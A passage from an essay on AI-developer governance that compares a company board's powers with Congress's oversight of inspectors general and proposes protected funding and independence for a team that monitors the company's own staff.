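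The greater difficulty is that independent agencies and inspectors general have a legislature behind them. Congress creates their posts, pays for them and can demand to know why someone has obstructed them. Caputo wants the board to play this part inside a company, but many boards lack the means:

| Source of strength | Congress | A developer's board | What could narrow the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
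| Mandate | Members win their seats from voters, and the president cannot remove them | Shareholders elect most directors, and at some companies the chief executive controls the vote | Directors whom an outside body appoints |
| Money | Sets its own budget and the agencies' budgets | Approves a budget that management has prepared | A fund that management cannot touch |
| Evidence | Can compel documents and testimony, with help from the courts | Can order employees to cooperate, but cannot compel former employees or outsiders | Contracts that require cooperation after someone leaves |
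| Publicity | Can hold public hearings | Directors usually have to keep company matters confidential | Advance permission to tell a regulator |

The mandate is the hardest to reproduce. Board ratification would add little at SpaceX, where Elon Musk controls the election of directors, but would add more at Anthropic, where a trust elects most of the board.

Funding is easier to protect. Suppose a protected team of 20 people costs $500,000 per person per year. A $50 million fund would pay for the team for five years. The company should hold the fund in government bonds rather than its own shares, so that the team wouldn't reduce its own budget by delaying a profitable release. An outside trustee should make the payments, since a chief executive who controlled the account could freeze it.

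A board's lack of power to compel evidence matters most when an executive is under suspicion, because employees may fear the chief executive more than they fear a director. Civil servants may likewise fear their superiors more than they fear Congress, but Congress can make lying to it a crime. Direct access to the monitoring logs would make a board less dependent on testimony.

Formal powers also achieve little if nobody uses them. After the dismissals of January 2025, the Senate could have refused to confirm any new inspectors general until the president gave Congress proper reasons for removing the old ones, but it confirmed several of his nominees. Directors who have long been friends with a chief executive may be just as reluctant to use their powers.

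Caputo wrote about teams that test models, so his protections would need some changes to suit staff monitoring. An insider-threat team that nobody could dismiss might treat employees as the FDA treated its scientists. The protections should cover the chief audit executive and whoever decides on inquiries into senior people. The analysts who handle ordinary alerts can stay under the head of security.
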